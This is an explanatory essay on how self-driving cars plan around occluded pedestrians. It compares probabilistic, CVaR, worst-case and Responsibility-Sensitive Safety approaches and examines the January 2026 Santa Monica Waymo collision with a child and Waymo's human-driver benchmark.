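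The second rule, a chance constraint, lets the car drive at any speed that keeps the probability of a collision below a set limit. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) defend it on practical grounds, because a car that must rule out every possible collision may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. The limit is also a single number that a regulator could inspect. But the rule ignores how severe a collision would be. Once p is under the limit, it permits an impact at 11.8 m/s just as it permits one at walking pace.

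The third rule uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst cases, which here means the worst 1%. All the cases in which someone steps out fall within that 1%, so they are 100 times as common there as they are overall. The rule therefore minimises 30/v + 100p × 1,000,000 × u². It takes account of severity as well as probability, and the designer can adjust it by changing the share of cases averaged. Averaging over all cases gives expected cost again, and shrinking the share towards zero gives the worst case. Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone defend measures of this kind in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). They set out conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and show that CVaR meets them while the cut-off behind a chance constraint does not. However, the rule still needs a value for p, and there is no mathematical reason to choose a share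 of 1% rather than 5%.

The main attraction of the worst-case rule is that it needs no probabilities. Its supporters include the researchers who compute reachable sets, which are all the positions that another road user could occupy. Chen and colleagues concede that their probabilistic method cannot offer the same absolute guarantee. But the worst case still depends on assumptions. If a wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s², the safe speed falls from 8.4 to 6.4 m/s. And if parked cars leave just 2 metres of clear road before the next hiding place, the safe speed on a dry road is 2.7 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog, for the length of the street.

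For a single van, the worst-case rule looks like the best choice because it delays the car by 1.4 seconds and avoids an argument about probabilities that nobody knows. The rule may be impractical on a street lined with parked cars, where the designer needs to estimate those probabilities.

### Three simulated crossings

An early attempt by Thornton (2018), *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, shows how a careful planner can fail by getting stuck. Thornton simulated a crossing modelled on one at Stanford University, with a large parked vehicle blocking the view. The state consisted of the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether someone was crossing. The action was to scale the desired speed by a percentage from 0 to 100. At each step the car observed how much of the area ahead its lidar could not reach and whether it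 had detected a pedestrian. The car earned 100 points for finishing the path, lost 50 for failing to yield, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 m/s with no pedestrian in view.

The POMDP controller was compared with a simpler one that slowed the car in proportion to the hidden area. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simpler controller's car slowed, went back up to speed and narrowly missed her. The POMDP car slowed to about 2 m/s and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer around it. Its steering software planned less far ahead at lower speeds, so it could no longer find a way past. Thornton judged the car too conservative and proposed improving the observation model. The car was right not to drive through, because there was someone on the crossing, but it should not have got into a position where it could neither see her nor go around the parked vehicle.

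Thornton used the QMDP shortcut, reasoning that the car's actions did not gather information. This reasoning is questionable here because moving forward and out changes what the lidar can reach.

The 2025 study by Wang, Jia and colleagues uses a chance constraint. Pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s and at random intervals in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Beforehand, the software simulates the crossing many times from each combination of position and speed, with the car cruising and braking only when it detects someone. The share of runs without a collision is the safety probability, Ψ. The car then cruises for as long as Ψ stays above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that the designer tolerates. If it falls below that, the controller makes the smallest change to the acceleration u that satisfies

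(dΨ/dv) u + (dΨ/dx) v ≥ −0.2 (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where x is the car's position and v its speed. The left side is the rate at which safety is changing. When Ψ is too low the right side is positive, so the car has to move towards safer combinations of speed and position. Often this means slowing down on the approach and then, past a critical point, speeding up to get clear.

With ε at 5%, and the car starting 120 metres away at 6 m/s, each controller made 50 runs:

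| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Fixed braking whenever there is any risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Worst-case planning with reachable sets | 90% | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driver | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Constant speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

The chance constraint was faster than every controller that matched its safety, and it kept that advantage in the two other settings that Wang, Jia and colleagues report in most detail. But 50 runs are too few to show whether the method is safe enough for real streets. A single collision lowers the success rate from 100% to 98%, and even 50 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 6%. A tolerance of 5% for each crossing would also be far too high for a real car. The test pedestrians came from the same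 distribution used to compute Ψ, so the results show how the method performs when its probabilities are right.

The reachable-set planner is supposed to guarantee safety, so its 90% result is surprising. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute its collisions to an inaccurate model of how the simulated car responds to its controls, and a worst-case guarantee covers only the cases that the model allows.

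Chen and colleagues use a harder test, in which pedestrians hesitate, turn back, stop in the middle of the road, accelerate suddenly or rush out when the car is close. Their planner follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions both to reach its goals and to reduce its uncertainty. In an ordinary POMDP, information has value only if it improves a later decision, but this planner gets a separate bonus for actions that could settle whether a pedestrian is in view. In a set fraction of the futures it simulates, the pedestrian abruptly surges forward, reverses or freezes.

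Over 600 runs, the active-inference car hit the pedestrian 5.3% of the time. A planner that reacted only to visible people hit the pedestrian in 82.2% of runs, and one that also slowed to a fixed low speed near the obstacle did so in 41.3%. A planner trained by reinforcement learning hit the pedestrian in 27.5% of runs. It got past the obstacle in 4.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for the active-inference car, but it drove almost the same path no matter when the pedestrian appeared.

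That 5.3% depended heavily on the initial probability the designers set for a pedestrian being there. The car collided in 5.3% of runs when that probability was 80%, 12.0% when it was 40%, 29.3% when it was 20%, and 75.0% when it was zero. Raising the share of "what if" futures from none to 80% cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3% and added about 1.2 seconds to each trip. All five types of pedestrian entered the road, so a high initial probability was bound to reduce collisions. The collision rates do not measure how often such a car would crawl past vans with nobody behind them.

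### Hidden intentions and a real car

The same mathematics applies when the other person is visible but their intentions are not. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023), Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues simulated a car joining a main road from a slip road. A neural network used each driver's past movements to estimate how aggressive and attentive they were, and a tree search tried out manoeuvres such as merging or giving way. The car merged in front of the approaching driver if that driver was normal. With an aggressive driver, it first sped up, then gave way and merged behind, a second later than it did with the normal driver.

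The planner's results were close to those of the QMDP shortcut, so Arbabi and colleagues concluded that gathering information brought little benefit in this setting. A merging car learns about the other driver just by carrying on, so it rarely has to drive differently to find out more. But a car behind a van may have to slow down or move over to see past it.

Trials with real vehicles are much more modest. In *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues ran 46 trials at a university test ground with an automated Lincoln MKZ and a manikin mounted on a remote-controlled car. The manikin was visible throughout to a camera on a lamp post. The uncertainty was about whether the car or the "pedestrian" would cross first, and whether the pedestrian was reckless or cautious. When the pedestrian was detected approaching the crossing, the car slowed to 3 m/s,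 and the POMDP planner took over for the last 14 metres, with 0.2 seconds to plan each step. In the trials they describe, the car let a reckless pedestrian cross and went ahead of a cautious one who had stopped. They give no overall collision rate. The trials show that such a planner can run on a car, but not how it would handle a hidden person on a public street.

In simulation, this planner also gathered information by tending to keep the car at a moderate speed, and the pedestrian's response revealed who would go first. Earlier research had found that human drivers who are unsure about a pedestrian instead slow down first and then decide. Hsu and colleagues interpret the planner's behavior as an efficient way to communicate, but the pedestrian might feel hurried out of the way, and she would not expect it from a considerate driver.

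### Too little time and invented numbers

Whether these planners are fast enough depends on how much of the street they represent. Chen and colleagues needed about 18 milliseconds per step on a graphics card with 100 particles and 100 candidate plans, and 89 milliseconds with 500 particles and 400 plans. Both are fast enough for ten decisions a second, but the scene had only one obstacle and one pedestrian. The merging planner took about 200 milliseconds for each pass through its search tree and made 150 passes per decision, or 30 seconds in total. In that time a car at 13.4 m/s travels about 400 metres. The code was an unoptimised research program on an ordinary processor, so better engineering would help a great deal. More road users would make planning slower. In an example from Lauri and colleagues, a planner that considers two possible behaviours for each of n road users has 2ⁿ combinations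 to deal with.

Planners can save time by computing results in advance, as Wang, Jia and colleagues do with their table of safety probabilities, or by sampling fewer futures. DESPOT, the solver in the Lincoln, samples a fixed number of random scenarios. With three actions, five steps and 500 scenarios, the bottom level of its tree has about 120,000 nodes (3⁵ × 500), while that of the full tree might have 24 million.

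A planner that relies on random samples can miss a hidden pedestrian. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is behind the van, 500 samples will contain no pedestrian about 60% of the time, and the planner will then behave as if the street were certainly empty. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the samples will almost never include a pedestrian. The designer has to add the dangerous cases deliberately and correct for their rarity, raise the starting probability, or leave the rare cases to a separate safety rule.

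The designers chose many of the probabilities in these studies themselves. In the Lincoln's model, a reckless pedestrian who intends to go first sticks to that intention with a probability of 0.3 when the gap is small, and a cautious one with a probability of 0.14. Hsu and colleagues say that psychological experiments and data collection could supply more precise values. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could choose the starting belief from the scene, with a high value when a bus is stopped at a crossing. Somebody would still have to check that the model was well calibrated.

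The rewards are just as arbitrary. In Thornton's model, the penalty for failing to yield to a pedestrian is half the size of the reward for finishing the route. Researchers adjust this setting until the car drives sensibly, and surely never meant it as a judgement about what a person is worth. The 80% probability that someone is behind the van serves much the same purpose. Such settings are legitimate engineering, but it would be misleading for a company to present the resulting speed as the outcome of a risk calculation, because the designer chose the level of caution beforehand.

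### People and events outside the model

A planner can prepare only for states its model contains. In Thornton's simulation, a pedestrian on the crossing always stands still. Chen and colleagues assume that people cross at right angles to the lane, which leaves out a child running diagonally after a ball. The "what if" futures add other kinds of behaviour, but only ones the designers have thought of.

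More computing does not help with this and can do harm. One planner that Arbabi and colleagues tested treated every driver as normal. Its average reward rose with more searching, up to 16 passes through the tree, then fell, because longer searches made it more confident in a false assumption. The network that predicted other drivers was also unreliable in some situations. It had been trained only on traffic without collisions, and it failed to predict what would happen when vehicles came close to crashing. The search could therefore select a manoeuvre that would be catastrophic in reality. Arbabi and colleagues added a penalty for getting too close to the car behind, which kept the planner away from situations that its model predicted poorly.

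One way to detect such gaps is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The networks agree in familiar scenes, where the data largely fix the answer, but their answers spread out in unfamiliar scenes, where each network extrapolates in its own way. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a half-visible pedestrian beside the van will step out. Their estimates are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12% for one pedestrian, and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 45% for another. Both sets average 10%, so a planner that received only the average would treat the two pedestrians alike. The standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points for the first and 17.5 for the second, and the car could treat the larger standard deviation as a reason to slow down or ask for remote assistance.

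Angelos Filos, Panagiotis Tigas and colleagues tested this idea on simulated driving in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Their planner scored each possible trajectory with several networks, could rely on the most pessimistic score, and could query a human expert when the networks disagreed too much. It detected and recovered from some kinds of unfamiliar scene, but not all. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) casts doubt on how much the disagreement itself contributes. Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could match a group of smaller ones in estimating uncertainty on unfamiliar data. They tested image classification, so the result may not apply to driving.

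Networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps. If none of them was trained on examples of collisions, all of them may confidently predict that the other driver will brake in time. A low threshold for disagreement catches more unusual cases but also slows the car for harmless ones. The warning also does little to prevent a collision with a pedestrian who is completely out of sight, because five networks that receive the same images of an ordinary parked van may well agree about the scene whether or not somebody is standing behind it.

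## The child struck in Santa Monica in January 2026

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from between two stopped vehicles. The planners in the previous section faced the same problem in simulation.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the collision. The Waymo, a Jaguar, had just let a passenger out in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it, a Chevrolet Suburban.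 The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

She was crossing in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a local news article, infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but the published figures don't establish this. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes less than 4 metres of hard braking, so the car probably had several metres after the 15 mph zone in which to speed up legally, and going from 15 to 17 mph at a moderate 1.5 m/s² takes about 4 metres. The NTSB has not published the car's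 speed inside the slower zone. If the car sped up after leaving that zone, it did so while passing a queue of vehicles outside a school, which was not obviously careful, even if it was lawful.

Newton also reports that the NTSB concluded the car "did not behave recklessly", but the board's preliminary account contains no such finding. All aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and the board had not named a probable cause by early September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, appears not to have closed or upgraded its own investigation.

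### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo defended the car's driving in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. The company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

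The human driver in this comparison is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of how a sober, alert person watching the hazard would brake or swerve. No real driver is always in that state, so Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) presents it as a higher standard than ordinary human driving.

Older models often gave the driver a fixed reaction time, measured in experiments where people responded to a sound or a brake light. Waymo argues that such models make people too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. It is also hard to say when the clock should start on a real road, where a hazard may take several seconds to develop. NIEON's clock starts when something violates the driver's expectations. The response time then depends on the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the situation takes to become plain. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues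 (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the relation as a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.7, both invented numbers, a driver would take 0.54 seconds to respond to a child who came into full view within 0.2 seconds. The driver would take 1.8 seconds to respond to a car that drifted out of its lane over 2 seconds.

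Once the model responds, its deceleration increases at a constant rate up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The model can also steer, and Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver must choose without knowing the outcome, so this part of the method favours the human.

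Waymo's researchers fitted the response times to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) then used the model in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. The simulations replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with Waymo's software and then with the NIEON model. In the 16 cases where an emergency response was still needed, the software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every case.

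Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran a much larger test with more than 13,000 scenarios. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In some, people appeared from behind parked vehicles, and in one a pedestrian jumped from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed but don't say by how much.

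These simulations compare Waymo's software with the model without testing whether the model behaves like real people. Kusano and colleagues treat the Chandler results as support for NIEON, and a driver who would have prevented 10 of 16 fatal crashes is a demanding standard. But the results cannot show that an attentive person on 24th Street would have braked when the model did. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) warns that estimates of which collisions a skilled driver could prevent depend strongly on the driver model. It suggests calibrating such models with real people in a driving simulator, which would be a good way to test the 14 mph figure.

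That figure depends on a very short delay in braking. If both the car and the modelled driver brake at a steady 7 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3. The modelled driver therefore started braking 2.3 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, later than the car. Braking a tenth of a second sooner would have cut the modelled driver's impact speed from 14 to about 12 mph, and braking a tenth later would have raised it to nearly 16. Waymo adjusts the intercept to make its benchmark more or less strict, and uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. Waymo's post does not include the setting used for the 14 mph figure.

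### Whether 17 mph was too fast

NHTSA is investigating how the car drove in the seconds before the girl appeared. On 28 January it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), says the investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians around. The notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. The difference hardly affects the question of caution, because children may get out of cars in either situation.

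The regulator also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. It requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for the people nearby. That material could show whether the car had allowed for a child running out. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank.

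The published speeds do allow a rough estimate of how much slower the car would have needed to go. For a given deceleration over a given distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here, in mph, that amount is

17² − 6² = 253

A car that started at √253 mph, or about 16 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her. By this calculation, driving 1 mph slower would have prevented the collision.

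The calculation simplifies a good deal. Waymo rounded both speeds, and an error of half a mile per hour in the first would change the answer by about the same amount. A slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act, which would have helped a little. The calculation ignores the girl's movement too. A car braking from the same place at an initial 16 mph would have reached her path about 0.2 seconds later, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 60 centimetres in that time. She came from the car's left and was already in front of its right headlight when it struck her, so she might have got clear.

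If the car had been slower all the way up the street, it would have been further back when she ran out. A faster car might have passed before she appeared at all. One collision therefore cannot settle what the right speed was. Waymo has to choose a speed for every such queue without knowing when, or whether, a child will run out. Slowing down helps on average. For each gap in the queue there is a short period when the car is too close to stop but has not yet gone by. Its length is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or

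t + v / 2a

where t is the reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. With an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it lasts 0.74 seconds at 17 mph and 0.52 seconds at 10 mph. Any impact during that period is also gentler at the lower speed.

### A reference driver who starts at the same speed

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance is what a driver does early to prevent an emergency, such as keeping a safe following distance, obeying the speed limit and allowing for areas hidden from view. Collision avoidance is urgent braking or steering once an emergency has begun. They built NIEON to measure only collision avoidance, so when their simulations put it in place of Waymo's car, they leave everything the car did before the emergency unchanged, including its speed.

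This is a sensible way to isolate reactions, but it means that Waymo's figure of 14 mph is for an attentive person already driving past the queue at 17 mph. It isn't evidence of whether such a person would have been driving that fast.

Extending the arithmetic to other speeds shows that the comparison reveals little about the approach. Suppose the car always starts braking at the same place, the modelled driver always starts 0.3 seconds later, and both brake equally hard. From an approach speed of u mph, the car hits the girl at √(u² − 253) mph and the modelled driver hits her at √(u² − 253 + 160u/17) mph. Starting later adds 14² − 6² = 160 to the square of the impact speed when the approach speed is 17 mph, and proportionately more at higher speeds.

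| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Modelled attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 19 mph | Hits her at nearly 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at 11 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If the car had been approaching at 25 mph, it would have hit her at more than three times the actual speed, and Waymo could still have said that it outperformed an attentive human. At 10 mph, nobody would have been hurt, but Waymo would have had no advantage to report. On the same assumptions, a person with the modelled driver's slower reactions would have stopped in time from just under 12 mph, which is a better result than the Waymo car's.

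Kusano and colleagues describe a case in which changing the software also changed the benchmark. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version braked early and hard where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The number of simulated collisions rose, but the comparison with NIEON barely changed, because the car's new behaviour also altered when the reference driver began to react. The researchers judged the new version more cautious and made no further changes. They may well have been right, but they had to judge this from the driving itself, because the comparison could not show which version was more cautious.

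### Waymo's best reply

Waymo can fairly answer that the comparison may have favored the human driver by assuming the same speed as the car, which was driving 8 mph below the speed limit where it hit the girl. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. On the figures above, an attentive driver going 25 mph would have struck her at almost full speed.

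Waymo's crash record is also relevant because it includes collisions regardless of how they began. A car that approached hazards badly would have more of them, even with excellent brakes. Waymo's safety data show about 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than its human benchmark, and 92% fewer with a serious injury. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, a spokesperson also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In Waymo's earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a vehicle turning across its path.

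This is good evidence that the cars generally anticipate well, and much better than the comparison with NIEON. It is less reassuring about streets outside schools at drop-off time, which make up such a tiny share of the miles that a weakness confined to them would barely affect the average. KQED reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, but two events are too few to give a useful rate.

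### Modelling how people approach a hazard

A reference driver that chose its own speed could test how a car approaches a hazard. This would require a model of what attentive people do before a hazard appears, and such models are less developed than models of braking. One candidate is the model in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, whose simulated driver moves over to see past a parked bus. It is based on active inference, the theory behind one of the planners in the previous section. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies the same theory to human drivers in emergencies. Scanlon and colleagues also class Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the subject of the next section, as a model of conflict avoidance, but it sets limits that a driver should respect rather than describing how people behave.

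Anticipation may also affect reactions, which makes it harder to test the two separately. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a driver's response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver brakes once the probability that a child is running out reaches 50%, and that every tenth of a second of watching her multiplies the odds by four. A driver who began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about 0.5 seconds. One who had noticed the school and the queue, and began at 1 in 20, needs about 0.2 seconds. The 0.3 seconds saved in this example is as large as the gap between Waymo's car and its modelled driver. NIEON's straight line has no separate term for such expectations, so they can enter only through the judgement of when the surprise began.

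Someone would also have to decide which drivers to model. Typical drivers may speed past schools, and few parents would accept them as the standard. British law will instead hold automated cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would presumably also take care when approaching a school.

A first step would be to measure how fast people drive past the queue on 24th Street on school mornings. If most attentive drivers slow to 10 mph, Waymo's car was not driving as people there would expect, however well it braked. If they pass at 20 mph, the car was already more careful than they are, but there would still be a case for going slower. It had just dropped off a passenger at the school and had nobody on board, and passing 30 metres of stopped vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added less than three seconds.

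## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its minimum-distance rule

A safe speed for passing a queue of vehicles outside a school depends on what the car assumes about the people between them. The POMDP planners described earlier give each possibility a probability. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed setting limits on what the car assumes others will do instead. Under their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car assumes, for example, that the vehicle ahead will never brake harder than a certain rate. The car must be ready for any behaviour within these limits, so that it never causes a crash as long as others stay within them.

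All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They doubted that test driving could prove a car safe. By their estimate, human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and the public would expect machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that would take some 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Engineers can check a rule about distances and braking by calculation.

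No rule can keep a car out of every crash. On a busy motorway, a car in the middle lane has nowhere to go if its neighbours swerve into it. The Mobileye researchers therefore started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
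3. Do not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

RSS works with any planner, including a learned one. It limits how the car may accelerate for each nearby road user, and the car follows the strictest limit. When a gap is too small, this limit can override any trajectory a neural network proposes, and calculating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. This requires much less computation than working out every position that other road users could reach, which is the method in the next section.

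### When a car has to respond

RSS sets one minimum distance along the road and another across it. A situation is dangerous when two road users are closer than both minimums. Cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise but far enough apart sideways, so the situation is not dangerous. If one drifts towards the other until the sideways distance is also unsafe, the proper response is to stop drifting.

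If a car gets too close to the one ahead in its lane, the proper response is to brake. During a response time ρ, it may still accelerate at up to a stated rate. It must then brake at no less than a stated minimum rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

To prove that this prevents collisions, suppose the rear car starts at a safe distance and the gap then shrinks to the minimum. By definition, the minimum leaves enough room for the rear car to accelerate throughout its response time, then brake at the stated rate and stop without hitting the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap, in which case the same argument applies again, or stops without contact and stays stopped until the gap is safe.

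The same reasoning applies to every pair of road users. Their required responses do not conflict, because each one only makes a car brake or stop moving sideways. If everyone complied, there would be no collisions. Not everyone does, so the practical claim is only that a car that complies will not hit the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse.

### The following distance, term by term

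For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The terms are:

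- v_r ρ = 20 metres, the distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds.
- ½aρ² = 1 metre, the extra distance if it is accelerating at the time.
- (v_r + aρ)² / 2b = 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres, its braking distance from the higher speed of 22 m/s.
- v_f² / 2B = 20² / 16 = 25 metres, the front car's braking distance. The formula subtracts this because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

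The minimum gap is therefore 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 26 m |
| Response takes 0.5 seconds | 40 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 92 m |

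At 20 m/s, a car takes 2.8 seconds to cover a gap of 56.5 metres and 1.3 seconds to cover one of 26 metres. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,170 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,300 with the shorter. The traffic is the same in both cases, and the gap is shorter only because the designer has promised that the car will brake harder.

If the car can't brake as hard as promised, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the car keeps a 26-metre gap because its designer expects it to brake at 8 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². In the worst case the formula covers, it hits the stopped car ahead at 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h. The check would have rated the gap as safe until the front car braked.

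Designers can also keep some braking capacity in reserve. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, describes b as the rear car's maximum comfortable braking and B as the front car's emergency braking. In the example, a car that plans to brake at 4 m/s² but can brake at 8 m/s² has about 30 metres to spare.

Other safety models use different values. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a model in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 7 m/s² for the front car. If the rear car does not accelerate during the reaction time, the gap at 20 m/s is about 22 metres, including the model's 2-metre allowance at standstill. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3.3 metres to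 the original 56.5-metre gap. The added distance could be a serious drawback for a car that relies on outside computers for part of its driving, as examined in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

Real traffic data show the same sensitivity. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) applies a related measure, which also depends on assumed braking and reaction times, to 745,540 frames of recorded expressway traffic. Some patterns held across the range of assumptions, especially that risk was concentrated where the following car was accelerating towards the one ahead. But the ranking of locations by average risk changed with the assumed values.

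The formula's proof also assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 metres. But the rear car closes 3 metres on the front car during its response time and another 4.5 before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. The formula's gap is too small because the cars come closest while both are still moving. A developer whose car brakes unusually well would need a second formula for this case.

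*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions, carried out in KeYmaera X, theorem-proving software for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof carries over to code generated from the model, which can run in simulation, but it cannot establish how hard a particular lorry will brake.

Cars approaching each other need a longer distance between them because their braking distances add up. Suppose a car passes the stopped van at 5 m/s while another comes towards it at 13.4 m/s (30 mph). Both take 1 second to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. RSS expects the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder, so suppose it brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s². They must then be at least 66 metres apart, and the distance must remain safe for as long as the passing car is in the oncoming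 car's path.

### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. If the car assumes no limit on how hard vehicles ahead can brake, it must treat every moving vehicle in front as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. If it assumes too low a limit, it will encounter drivers who brake harder than that.

The engineering standards body IEEE addressed the problem in standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard concerns the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common situations, it lists the quantities for which a developer must assume a limit. When a car follows another, the developer must assume a limit on how hard the one ahead will brake. When a car passes close to a cyclist,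 the quantities include the cyclist's sideways speed and acceleration. For junctions with a blocked view, the list covers road users who may be hidden.

The standard does not specify values for these assumptions or a threshold for passing. At the time, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead slow at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN's lane-keeping rules classify any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre.

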